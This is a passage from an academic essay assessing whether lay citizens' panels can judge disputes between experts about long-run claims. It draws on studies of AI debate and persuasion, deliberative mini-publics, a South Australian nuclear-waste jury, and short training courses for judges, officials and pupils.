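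Debate's benefit depends on the judge as well as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected their errors through debate, but AI judges with mistaken beliefs did not. When the judge was the model Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy from 91 to 93 per cent if its starting beliefs were sound, but lowered it from 13 to 8 per cent if they were mistaken. In a study of 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that neither confidence nor self-reported experience correlated with accuracy, so a panel can't easily use either to tell which of its members judged well.

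### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that when nobody argued the other side, making AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This suggests that persuasion does not follow the truth closely in that setting. They had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions. AI tools and professional fact-checkers then assessed 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

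The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than half a point on average.

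This is encouraging in one respect, because people responded to what looked like evidence. But they couldn't check a stream of claims during a nine-minute chat, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after the chat, people still retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

The study doesn't measure *q*, because most political questions have no agreed right answer and a model could make false claims in support of a sensible policy. The study does show what can happen when a speaker is selected only for changing minds and has no opponent.

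Debate experiments from 2024 had the opposite result. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people about stories they couldn't read, while two AI debaters that had the text argued for different answers. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the story. As Rahman and colleagues recount, human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. A better debater was also better at exposing flaws in its opponent's argument, which was easier when the opponent was wrong.

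### When persuasion follows the truth

These experiments suggest that the clearest requirement for the more persuasive expert to be likely to be right is a competent opponent. In the COVID-19 study, both sides were copies of the same model, so neither was the more skilful speaker. Real experts are often less evenly matched, as with Köhler and Wichmann on German television.

An opposing expert helps only if listeners can recognise a good objection. Levett and Kovera's jurors became no better at judging a flawed study after hearing it criticised, but jurors who saw the flaws demonstrated did improve. Khan's judges could rely on the quotations without understanding the whole story. Experts therefore need to tie their objections to something listeners can check, as the optimist did by pointing the dentist to the housing plan.

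Time to reply probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. The mathematics students improved when their experts had three chances to give reasons and answer each other. Because this added both reasons and replies, the experiment can't show how much the replies contributed. Still, an expert can only correct her opponent's false statements by replying, and a rushed hearing favours whichever expert can make more claims than the other has time to answer.

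All these conditions are harder to meet for long-run claims. Almost every experiment with a known answer used a question that someone could already settle. The mathematics experts had seen the solution, Khan's debaters had the story, and the COVID-19 debaters could cite published research. No one can yet observe what will happen to the wells over the next fifty years. Even if the optimist is right about the clay, she may have no evidence to show the residents that her colleague can't reasonably dispute.

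The 63 per cent from the COVID-19 debates is therefore probably too high for disputes like this one. Suppose it applies only to disputes that depend on something people can check now, and that in all others the more persuasive expert is right half the time. If a fifth of long-run disputes are checkable, *q* is 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.53. If persuasive experts are right slightly less often than their rivals when no one can check them, as Tetlock's findings about fame suggest, *q* could be lower still. Using 0.45 instead of 0.5 gives about 0.49.

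These shares are guesses, but they show what someone defending premise 5 has to establish. Persuasiveness is a useful sign of accuracy when experts face capable opponents on checkable questions. On a question like the one about the clay, it may be almost no evidence of accuracy, and it would be misleading only if something, such as the way organisers choose speakers, made the expert who is wrong more persuasive.

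## What lay panels do with expert testimony

Most participants in the persuasion experiments judged alone, after a single video or within minutes. Members of a mini-public can question the experts, discuss the testimony with each other and think about it overnight. According to premise 4, they will still follow whichever expert is most persuasive. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by changing which experts a panel hears, or in what order, and by studying what members say to each other.

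### Changing the order of the experts

In March 2021, researchers in Finland held an online mini-public on the country's measures against COVID-19. They sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, and 70 people took part on both days of the weekend, for about four hours a day. One group of 35 questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist on Saturday, then a senior city doctor and an epidemiologist on Sunday. The other 35 questioned the same four people in the opposite order.

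The lawyer and the sociologist were more critical of strict, compulsory measures, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules. If members followed whoever they had just heard, the two groups' views should have moved in opposite directions on Saturday and back on Sunday. If first impressions lasted, the groups should have ended the weekend further apart.

Only one result fitted either pattern. After questioning the health experts, the second group was more in favour of clear orders instead of recommendations, but this shift disappeared once it had heard the lawyer and the sociologist. The researchers also combined members' support for five restrictions, such as closing schools, into an index from 0 to 50. Support rose a little in both groups on both days, perhaps partly because the epidemic was getting worse. The rise was slightly larger each day in the group that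 had just questioned the lawyer and the sociologist, by 0.66 points on Saturday and 0.31 on Sunday. These differences were not statistically significant and were in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction.

Both groups also rated Sunday's experts higher than Saturday's, including for assertiveness and how well they justified their answers. But the group that heard the health experts on Sunday moved slightly less towards restrictions that day than the other group. It should have moved further if members had followed the experts who impressed them more.

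The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Scores on the index had a standard deviation of 11.46 points before the event. If people's scores in successive surveys had a correlation of 0.8, which is my guess, the standard deviation of the changes would be 11.46 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 7.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be 7.2 × √(2/35), or about 1.7 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around Saturday's difference of 0.66 would run from about −2.7 to 4.1 points. The true difference would have had to be at least about five points for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

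Even a larger experiment with the same design would not show whether the four experts had together persuaded everyone to accept restrictions, because both groups had heard all four by Sunday evening. Those experts also differed mainly in emphasis, whereas the two hydrologists contradict each other about a fact. The members had lived with the restrictions for a year, but few of the residents will have thought about clay before.

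The researchers suggest that the format may also be one reason they found so little effect. Members wrote the questions themselves in small groups, and each expert had about two minutes to answer, which left little room for a rehearsed performance.

### Panels that hear less from experts

The British innovation foundation Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services (*We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*). In half the workshops, participants could question an independent AI expert live. Attitudes to AI in the public sector, including trust and comfort, became more positive by 0.39 points on a five-point scale whether or not the expert was there.

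Despite this result, experts may still have influenced participants, because everyone had watched nine short animated videos that Nesta made with experts. Nesta had researched what participants would want to ask, and the videos answered many of those questions. So the trial compared some expert testimony with slightly more of it. To measure the experts' full influence, Nesta would have needed a group that saw no videos, or one that saw videos made with experts who held a different view. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the 0.39-point rise, if any, came from the videos.

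Nesta also warns that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, and that it involved only one expert and one topic. A live session might matter more when experts disagree, as they do in the residents' case.

Opinions can also change when no expert speaks. *For the Sake of the Future* (2021) describes a citizens' assembly in Satakunta, a region of south-west Finland then drafting its strategy for 2050. In autumn 2020, 55 residents met online for four hours. They had received a document about the region's population, economy and environment, and they spent the session discussing in small groups, without witnesses. Five of the ten groups first listened to a recording that asked them to imagine being in their home surroundings in 2050 at their current age.

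Before and after the event, participants rated whose perspective should guide the region's planning, on a scale from 0 (its present inhabitants) to 10 (its future ones). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55, and the imagination exercise made no significant difference. No climate scientist addressed the assembly, so a scientist's eloquence can't explain the rise. But there was no comparison group that did not deliberate, so we can't be sure that the discussion caused it either. Some participants may simply have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

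The researchers also asked participants to choose between three flood policies, and supplied the facts so that there was nothing for experts to dispute. Each policy would prevent 30 destructive floods over two generations. The first would prevent 20 in this generation and 10 in the next, the second 10 and 20, and the third none and 30. Deliberation did not significantly change which policy participants preferred, although it made them slightly more willing in general to make sacrifices for future generations. A panel that favours the present may therefore be acting on its members' priorities rather than misjudging experts.

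### How two Oregon panels tested claims

Surveys can show that panel members changed their opinions, but transcripts are more useful for learning why they believed one claim and doubted another. In *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, Rountree (2021) analysed complete recordings of two panels from Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. Each panel brings together 24 residents, chosen by a weighted lottery, who spend five days examining a proposal that the whole state will vote on. They hear campaigners from both sides, choose further witnesses from a list, and write a one-page statement that the state sends to every household with a registered voter.

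Both panels met in 2012. One considered whether to allow private casinos. The other considered ending the "corporate kicker", a rule that returned tax to companies when state revenue was more than 2 per cent above the forecast. The money would be spent on schools instead.

On the first day, the panels made long lists of what makes information reliable, including neutrality, relevance and verifiability. Over the week, verifiability came to matter much more to them than the rest. Rountree's examples suggest that members followed a rough sequence, though not a fixed procedure.

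Lay panels usually began by asking where a claim came from. When one member of the kicker panel doubted the claim that the change would not affect companies, others defended it because it came from a reputable economics institute.

The panelists wanted to read relevant documents for themselves when these existed. Opponents of private casinos said that Oregon's agreements with its Native American tribes prohibited such casinos. A state official sent the panel an example, which provided only that the tribes could stop running a community benefit fund if the state changed its constitution to allow casinos. The panelists concluded, over the tribal advocates' objections, that Oregon had not promised to keep private casinos out.

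The panel also separated countable figures from estimates. One member called the forecasts of economic impact "a scientific wild-assed guess". The statement included the state lottery's share of revenue, which was about 65 cents of every dollar from its own video terminals and would be 25 cents of every dollar from private casinos. Another member pointed out that, to make up the state's loss, the casinos would need to take in about two and a half times as much as the terminals lost. The panel left this out because it depended on how many customers would switch from the terminals to the casinos.

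Members looked more closely at a witness when they saw evidence of bias, but they did not disqualify her. The kicker panel considered inviting someone from the teachers' association. Members assumed she was very biased but saw reasons to hear her, since she understood school budgets and they had heard too little from her side. When a former police chief spoke against casinos, members of the other panel complained that she was biased and also that she had given no facts to support her position.

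When neither side could document its claim, the panel reported that the question was open. Each side in the casino debate had an economist, and their forecasts conflicted. The first key finding in the panel's statement was that economists disagree about the long-term economic impact. The members also changed "would" to "could" in a sentence about private casinos reducing the tribal casinos' revenue, although a tribal casino's advocates objected.

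This is close to the situation premise 4 describes, and the panel as a whole did not adopt either economist's forecast. But its standard had weaknesses. Members called a claim verifiable if they thought someone could check it, and they did not always check. A campaigner who knew this could easily attach a source to every claim. One dissenting economist may also be enough to make a panel change "would" to "could", even if nearly all other economists disagree with him. Voters could not tell from the panel's finding whether economists were evenly divided or one side had found a rare dissenter.

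Members also applied the standard unevenly. One argued that the panel should drop the claim that more casinos would create more problem gamblers, because a doctor who testified could not cite any research for it. Another member found the claim logical, and the first member could not persuade the whole panel to drop it.

This evidence comes from one researcher, Rountree, who read the transcripts of two panels and concentrated on the factual disputes that came up most often. The transcripts cannot show whether the panels would have reached the same conclusions if the witnesses had been better or worse speakers.

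Research on other juries is similarly mixed. Drury and colleagues studied how citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms used evidence, which can be personal and moral as well as technical. The Finnish researchers cited this study when they predicted that a panel might not absorb every field of expertise equally well. For example, the residents might remember a farmer's story about a ruined well long after they have forgotten how permeable the clay is. Rountree also cites a study by Roberts and colleagues, who found that expert witnesses at mini-publics doubted whether the members could understand technical evidence, but concluded that the members examined it closely and asked challenging questions.

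### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2016, the government of South Australia asked several hundred randomly selected citizens whether the state should take nuclear waste from other countries. It had already commissioned an expert inquiry, the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission (2016), which received more than 250 submissions on its issues papers. According to Stephen Mullighan MP's *Your say on our nuclear involvement*, the commission also heard 132 expert witnesses over 37 sitting days.

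The commission recommended that the state pursue the idea. In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, Green, who edits an anti-nuclear newsletter, puts the planned imports at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. According to World Nuclear News' *Australian Royal Commission delivers final report*, the commission advised that the state could build and run such a facility safely and could earn over A$100 billion more than it spent.

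This advice contained two different kinds of long-run claim. One was that rock and engineered barriers would contain the waste for far longer than anyone could monitor it, and the other was about money. Engineering News' *S Australia can safely increase nuclear participation, says report* gives estimates of A$257 billion in revenue and A$145 billion in costs over the facility's 120-year life. Ignoring the timing of the payments, revenue would have to be about 44 per cent below the estimate to eliminate the surplus. To judge how likely that was, a juror needed a view on what foreign customers would pay decades later, which the royal commission had inferred from published data on their willingness to pay.

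The state first convened a jury of about 50 people, who read the commission's report and picked out the issues that the public should discuss. A second jury had 350 members according to reports at the time, though Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, counts 328 in the final sessions. Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the process. The second jury met for six days over three weekends to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue storing and disposing of other countries' nuclear waste.

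The premier told parliament that the jury heard more than 100 witnesses (South Australian Hansard, 2016). If the jurors had spent seven hours a day hearing one witness at a time, each witness would have had about 25 minutes. But they spent the whole fourth day sharing what they had learned and drafting text, so no juror can have questioned more than a small share of the witnesses in depth.

The jury delivered its report on 6 November. Two thirds of the members did not want to pursue the plan under any circumstances, and one third supported pursuing it on certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists the majority's reasons. They thought that they had too little information to vote yes and that Aboriginal people had not consented, and they had no confidence in the economic case.

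These reasons did not require the jurors to decide which geologist was right. The second is a judgment about who should have a say, and nuclear engineers have no special authority on that question. The third concerns the forecast that was probably the most open to doubt. The first supports the verdict less well, because people who lack information can ask for more, and "under any circumstances" includes a future in which they have it.

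Trust in the government also mattered. Carson writes that the government often used its publicity material to promote an answer when it should have asked a question. Jurors arrived feeling that the government was pushing the plan on them, and some showed the facilitators leaflets as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers mostly explained how the royal commission had worked, but jurors wanted to know what the state would build.

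Distrust of a government gives jurors little reason to reject a claim about rock, but more reason to reject a plan that successive governments would have to manage for 120 years. The jurors' suspicions were not always accurate, however. Some accused newDemocracy's founder of favouring the plan because of his energy interests. Carson replies that the founder's family company had invested in solar power and left that business in 2014. If the company had kept that investment, he would have had a reason to oppose nuclear power rather than support it.

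Two thirds of the jurors voted against the conclusions of a year-long inquiry, even though they had those conclusions in front of them. This is clear evidence that they did not blindly defer to official experts. They may have followed the plan's more persuasive opponents instead, but there are at least two other explanations.

One possibility is that the jury was more hostile than the public from the start. World Nuclear News' *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal* reports a representative survey in which 43 per cent favoured pursuing a facility, 37 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were undecided. Even if we count every undecided person as an opponent, a random sample of 328 people from that population would contain two thirds opponents less than once in a thousand tries. So either many jurors changed their minds or the jury did not match the public's opinions, though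 the survey and the jury did not answer quite the same question. A minority report that the jury considered argued that the organisers had invited bias by announcing the topic before asking for volunteers. Carson thinks recruitment was remarkably free of skew, but the organisers had matched jurors to the population by demographic traits, not by their views on nuclear waste.

The other explanation is pressure from fellow jurors. In the later sessions, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no. Carson recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. A more balanced witness list would not have prevented this pressure, because it did not come from an expert witness.

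Nigel McBride, the head of the state's chamber of business, thought jurors had too little time to learn about a complex subject and fell back on fear. He also said, in a statement quoted by World Nuclear News, that small organisations with strongly negative agendas had skewed the report. Carson agrees that the process was rushed, and says a project of this size ideally needs two years, but this one had six months. Still, she thinks the jury's report contained evidence-based insights that neither the royal commission nor a parliamentary inquiry had produced. She was assessing her own organisation's project, though she is frank about its failures.

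We can't tell from this case whether lay panels judge long-run claims correctly. The facility does not exist, so nobody can check its economic forecast, and even a sound forecast would not refute the jurors' main reasons.

### Who chooses the witnesses

Members of the panels described here showed little sign of deferring blindly to the experts. Framing influences members in a different way, by affecting what they think the question is about and which considerations come to mind. Whoever chooses the witnesses can frame the question even if every member weighs the testimony carefully.

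Members of the Finnish panel asked the lawyer and the sociologist about emergency powers and the side effects of restrictions, and the two health experts about vaccines, virus variants and routes of infection. The order of the hearings made little difference, perhaps because everyone eventually heard both pairs. But the researchers had chosen all four experts, and if they had replaced the lawyer with an economist, members might have asked more about public debt and less about the constitution.

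The choice of witnesses can also mislead a panel. Suppose ten hydrologists have studied the aquifer independently, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and eight of them expect seawater to ruin the wells. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, that the eight are right. If the organisers invite one expert from each side for balance, the residents hear one opinion for and one against, and their odds stay at 1 to 1.

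Residents can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the ten are evenly split and the organisers happen to invite three pessimists, residents who treat them as a fair sample will put the chance of the wells failing at 93 per cent. In both cases the residents reason correctly from what they heard. Swapping the order of the speakers, as in Finland, or removing a live session after everyone had watched the same videos would not reveal the problem.

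None of these studies measured this kind of influence, which would require giving similar panels different lists of witnesses and comparing their conclusions. Oregon's panels had some protection because both campaigns sent their own advocates and members chose further witnesses, though only from a list that someone else had prepared. In South Australia, people on both sides thought someone had steered the process. Some jurors accused the organisers of manufacturing consent for the plan, while McBride complained about the influence of its opponents.

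The evidence therefore weakens premise 4. Members of these panels questioned experts, asked for documents and sometimes rejected official advice, and there is little sign that they simply followed the best speaker. But the worry behind the premise remains, because even a panel that weighs testimony carefully depends on whoever chose the testimony it would hear.

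## What short training changes

A panel that depends on whoever chose its witnesses might do better if its members knew enough to notice who was missing. According to premise 3, a short course won't teach them enough to do that. Whether that's true depends partly on what the course teaches. The residents could learn about the subject itself, such as how groundwater moves through clay, or they could learn to tell strong evidence from weak evidence in any field, or practise putting probabilities on future events. Researchers have studied all three kinds of course, but hardly ever with claims about the distant future.

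### Economics for judges

From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center, now part of George Mason University, taught hundreds of American federal judges basic economics in a course that lasted about two weeks. Antitrust cases, which concern monopolies, mergers and price-fixing, are a natural test of what the judges learned because both sides often hire economists who contradict each other.

In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) collected 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They called a case economically complex if the judge's written decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "economist", "regression" or "expert report". This gave them 222 complex cases and 492 simple ones. They checked whether either side had appealed, reasoning that parties with their own economists can tell when a judge has got the economics wrong, and will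 pay for an appeal only if they think a higher court might agree.

Parties appealed 50.5 per cent of the complex decisions and 26.2 per cent of the simple ones. Baye and Wright estimated that the course lowered the appeal rate in simple cases by about 11 percentage points, after adjusting for the year, court, plaintiff and type of case. They detected no effect in complex cases. They also detected no effect from the number of antitrust cases a judge had already decided.

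The course seems to have failed in cases where economists disputed difficult evidence, which would support premise 3, but the estimates are rough because trained judges made only 97 of the 714 decisions. The effect in simple cases was mostly significant only at the 10 per cent level. In complex cases, the fullest model gives an increase of 8.8 points, and the published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 32. The course could have helped as much in complex cases as in simple ones without the study detecting it.

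Appeals are also an indirect measure of error. Parties are more likely to appeal when a lot of money is at stake, and Baye and Wright could not observe the amount directly. Parties also have to predict what the higher court will think, and many of its judges had taken the same course, so they may have expected an appeal to fail if the ruling followed the style of the course, whether or not it was correct. Reversals would be a better measure, but there were very few. Higher courts reversed 13.6 per cent of the trained judges' appealed decisions (about three out of 22) and 23.7 per cent of the other judges'.

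Judges also chose whether to attend, and curious judges may be more likely both to sign up for a course and to write better decisions. Controlling for the judges' postgraduate degrees and the party of the president who appointed them barely changed the results, but neither measures curiosity. Wright worked at George Mason, the university that housed the centre, which is a reason to want an independent check, though he and Baye took most of their attendance data from a database run by critics of such courses.

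### How the same course moved rulings

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied the same course with a stronger design. They followed judges' decisions before and after the course and compared each judge with colleagues who attended in other years. The course was often oversubscribed and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so trained judges are unlikely to have simply got different cases.

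After the course, appeal judges were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges sent about 6 percentage points more of their criminal defendants to prison. The judges' opinions contained more economic language, but no more statistical language. Ash and colleagues had too few antitrust votes to draw a firm conclusion about those cases.

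In some versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies had begun to shift before the judges attended, so Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges enrolled because their views were already changing. The prison results did not have this problem. The design is also limited to measuring effects in the first few years after attendance.

Conservative foundations and corporations paid for much of the programme. Its founder, Henry Manne, recalled that he stressed antitrust when he asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, and that all of them gave it. The lecturers included liberal economists, but George Priest, who often taught on the course, thought Manne had kept them to topics where they could have little influence. Milton Friedman used his lectures to argue for legalising recreational drugs. The increase in prison sentences for drug crimes was only 4 points and not statistically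 significant, compared with about 8 points for other crimes.

None of this shows that the judges learned anything false. Ash and colleagues note that the teaching stayed within mainstream economics, and whether the new rulings were better depends on one's view of the old ones. But judges became harsher in criminal sentencing even though the course barely covered it. A judge who wanted to guard against the lecturers' outlook would not have known to watch for its influence in sentencing.

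The increase in economic language also makes Baye and Wright's result harder to interpret, because they used the words in a judge's decision to classify the case. If a trained judge mentions an economist in a moderately difficult case where an untrained judge would not, the case counts as complex instead of simple. The trained judges' remaining simple cases would then be easier on average, and parties might appeal fewer of them even if the course had improved nobody's judgement.

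So two weeks of teaching can change what overseers decide, but there is little evidence that it helps them choose between opposing experts. For the residents, the choice of teacher could matter as much as the choice of witnesses. If a former colleague of the optimist taught their weekend on groundwater, the residents might come away thinking of the optimist's assumptions about clay as the normal ones, even if every statement in the lectures were true.

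A more recent experiment, reported in Kayani and Shah's *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, avoided the problem of self-selection. In December 2025, Kayani and Shah gave about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of economics lessons. A randomly chosen half took a test of "judicial rationality" before the lessons, and the other half took it afterwards. Kayani and Shah report a significant improvement in at least one of their statistical models. This is weak evidence, because trying more models makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance.

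### Teaching officials to value experiments

The residents might do better with a course on evidence in general, which could be taught without taking a position on clay. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested such a course on about 200 Pakistani officials. They call the officials deputy ministers, but these were new recruits to senior government service, chosen by examination from about 15,000 candidates.

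Each official chose between a textbook on telling causes from correlations and a self-help book, but a lottery decided which one they got. The officials summarised their book in one essay and applied it to their job in another, and the best essays won prizes. Four months later they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it online.

Six months after getting the books, the officials had to choose between treating children for worms and building computer labs in a small city's schools. The researchers recommended the labs, so that any wish to please them would push officials away from the result they expected. They then showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial that had found that children treated for worms earned 13 per cent more per hour up to 20 years later.

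Among the officials trained in causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. It hardly changed among those who had received the self-help book. The increase came from trained officials who had expected an effect smaller than 13 per cent. Those who had expected a larger effect did not change their choice, as would be expected, since the trial gave them no new reason to favour deworming.

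The training also changed how much public money the officials would pay for evidence. They offered about four times as much as the other group for the results of a randomised trial, and about a third less for a simple comparison of incomes in schools with and without deworming. Their demand for the advice of senior officials did not change.

This is encouraging for the residents because the evidence concerned an effect two decades after the decision, which is rare in experiments on training. The course also worked about as well on officials who had asked for the self-help book, and on those with lower mathematics scores. Still, everyone in the study had passed an examination that about 99 per cent of candidates fail.

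It is less clear that the trained officials judged better. Experts dispute the long-run effects of deworming. Reviewers who pooled many trials of mass treatment found little average benefit for children's health or schooling, and the 20-year earnings figures come from a single programme in Kenya. Supporters reply that short trials miss gains that appear only in adulthood. The officials saw none of this argument, and many of them changed their policy after reading one favourable summary.

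An official who had fully absorbed the textbook might have asked whether other trials agreed, or whether children in this city had as many worms as the Kenyan children. Making people more responsive to evidence is useful only if they respond more to good evidence than to bad. Jurors can similarly become more sceptical without becoming more discerning, though the risk here is believing too much.

To test for discernment, researchers need to show trained people both strong and weak evidence. A second experiment does this with Pakistani tax officers. Under the registered plan (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer 2022), half of the officers would receive an experimental study showing that reminder letters raise tax collection, and half a correlational study of the same question. If the training teaches discernment, trained officers should respond more to the experimental study. In slides from January 2023,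 Mehmood, Chen and Naseer listed the analysis as still to come. They registered both experiments in December 2022, after publishing the deworming results, so the registration is not evidence that they predicted those results.

### Lessons in checking health claims

The Informed Health Choices project teaches people who are much less highly selected than Pakistani officials to assess claims about medical treatments, for instance by asking whether anyone has fairly compared people who had the treatment with people who didn't. *Does the use of the Informed Healthcare Choices (IHC) primary school resources* describes the plan for its trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. Pupils in the schools that got the course had nine 80-minute lessons, 12 hours in total, on 12 concepts for assessing such claims.

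Children who took the lessons became better at assessing these claims than children who didn't, and *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) found that they still had an advantage a year later. The adults kept less of what they had learned. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) found that parents who had listened to a podcast on the same subject had lost much of their initial gain after a year. Age may not explain the difference, because the children had a teacher and a textbook, while the parents had only listened.

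The project later ran trials in secondary schools, where pupils passed the test if they answered at least nine of 18 questions correctly. In Rwanda, teachers gave ten 40-minute lessons. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5 per cent of pupils in the trained group passed a year later, compared with 19.5 per cent of the others. In Kenya, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 61.7 per cent of the trained group passed just after the course and 53.2 per cent passed a year later.

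Less than seven hours of lessons made a large and fairly lasting difference in Rwanda. But a year later, about half of the trained pupils in both countries still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The lessons are also about mistakes that specialists already know how to spot. A resident who had taken them might notice that a farmers' group was comparing wells in wet years with wells in dry ones, a mistake neither hydrologist is likely to make. Such a course should help a panel most when it judges claims from lobbyists, campaigners and written public submissions, and least when it judges between two competent experts.

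Success on a test may not carry over to decisions, either. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies (2026)* describes an online course in behavioural economics for public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers randomly assigned officials to take a seven-question test before or after the course, and those who took it after scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. Part of the test covered what the course had just taught, and the researchers did not measure policy decisions.

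### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested the shortest course. Its volunteers competed in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, answering questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, revise their forecasts as evidence came in, average independent estimates, and watch for common biases.

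Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in every year of the tournament. If an untrained forecaster gives a 55 per cent chance to an event that then happens, her Brier score is 0.45², or 0.2025. Lowering that score by 6 to 11 per cent corresponds to a forecast of between 56.4 and 57.5 per cent. The gain is small, but impressive for an hour of training.

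Some of the improvement may have come from effort rather than better reasoning, because in the first year trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. The volunteers were also unusual, since about two thirds of those in the later years had some postgraduate education.

The larger problem for the residents is the time horizon. The research group AI Impacts notes that the forecasters' questions were about events a few months to a year away. The forecasters could follow the news, change their minds and see their scores, but the hydrologists will probably never see theirs.

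One of the lessons could still help. The residents could ask how many coastal aquifers with similar rates of pumping turned salty within thirty or fifty years. In some of those cases, pumping began long enough ago that the outcome is known, so the answer would not depend on either hydrologist's model. If 12 out of 40 turned salty, the residents could start from 30 per cent and ask each hydrologist why this aquifer should be different. They would need help to decide which aquifers count as similar, and the hydrologists might disagree about that too, but the disagreement would be narrower and about cases that people have already observed.

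### A year of learning

These courses are much shorter than the learning year that John proposes for a futures assembly. If members studied seven hours a day for 200 days, they would complete 1,400 hours of study. That is more than a hundred times as long as the Ugandan lessons and about twenty times as long as the judges' course, assuming the judges had ten seven-hour days.

But the judges studied one subject, while a futures assembly would deal with every area of policy that affects future generations. If members divided their year equally between twenty areas, the number Guerrero's lottery-chosen legislatures would cover, they would have 70 hours for each. The judges had the same amount of time for basic economics, and Baye and Wright could detect no benefit from it in complex cases. In practice, members would have less time, because the year also has to cover civics and the assembly's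 legal structure and history. The year looks more adequate if members specialise, or if they spend much of it on general skills that apply to every area.

John's plan in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* would have members spend part of their learning year evaluating an assembly from about 30 years earlier and deciding its bonus. They would see what their predecessors expected, what they did about it and how it turned out. This is as close as anyone could come to practising long-run judgement with feedback, and none of the short courses offers it. But the first few assemblies would have no predecessor from that long ago to study, and one assembly's decisions may provide only a handful of independent outcomes, far fewer than the 36 or so in the earlier calculation.

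A longer course also gives teachers more time to pass on their outlook. Two weeks were apparently enough to change how judges ruled on pollution and prison. John would let the assembly's experts serve for as long as its members or longer, so the same people might teach several assemblies in a row. A referee suggested overlapping members' terms so that experienced members could teach new ones. John found the idea plausible but worried that a distinctive culture would pass from one cohort to the next and drift away from the society around it.

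Nobody has tested a learning year, so we can only guess at its benefits from much shorter training. In the Pakistani trial, reading the textbook and writing the essays raised officials' ratings of the importance of quantitative analysis by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* After the lecture and discussion, the difference was 1.5 points. The researchers took the second measurement at the end of the same online session, so some of the extra gain may have faded within days. Most of the effect came from work that the officials did on their own over a few weeks, which offers one hint about how to use a learning year.

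### What the residents could learn in a weekend

None of these studies tests premise 3 directly. To do that, researchers would have to train some people and not others, have them all choose between two disagreeing experts, and know which expert was right. The antitrust study comes closest, but it uses appeals as a substitute for known right answers.

The premise is still too strong if it means that a short course cannot improve the residents' indirect evidence. In a weekend, they could learn to ask what happened to similar aquifers, whether the experts who agree with each other worked independently, and what each model predicts for the next three years. People have learned similarly difficult skills in a few hours. The residents would then need someone to answer their questions, and the answers might favour one hydrologist.

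If the answers favour neither hydrologist, a short course in hydrology is unlikely to settle the matter, because both have studied the subject for years and still disagree about the clay. A course could help the residents follow the dispute and see which parts of it affect the decision, though an opposing expert who demonstrates a flaw can teach some of this during the hearing.

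## Comparison with elected legislatures

The residents may be the right people to decide about pumping even if they cannot settle the dispute about the clay, as long as every alternative is worse. According to Premise 6, the region's elected legislature would decide better, whether because it gets better advice, is more skilled with evidence, or has to face voters.

### How legislators use experts

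Few legislators could rerun either hydrologist's model. Landa and Pevnick cite figures in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* showing that more than half the members of the US Congress were lawyers or bankers. Legal training may help a legislator cross-examine a hydrologist, but it doesn't cover how fast seawater moves through clay.

Legislators deal with competing expert claims mainly by dividing up the work. A member of the US House of Representatives can hire up to 18 permanent staff, and committees have their own specialists. A legislator who sits on a water committee for ten years hears dozens of hydrologists and learns which ones their peers respect. But members often seek seats on committees that matter to their own districts, so a water committee may contain many members whose voters want to pump water.

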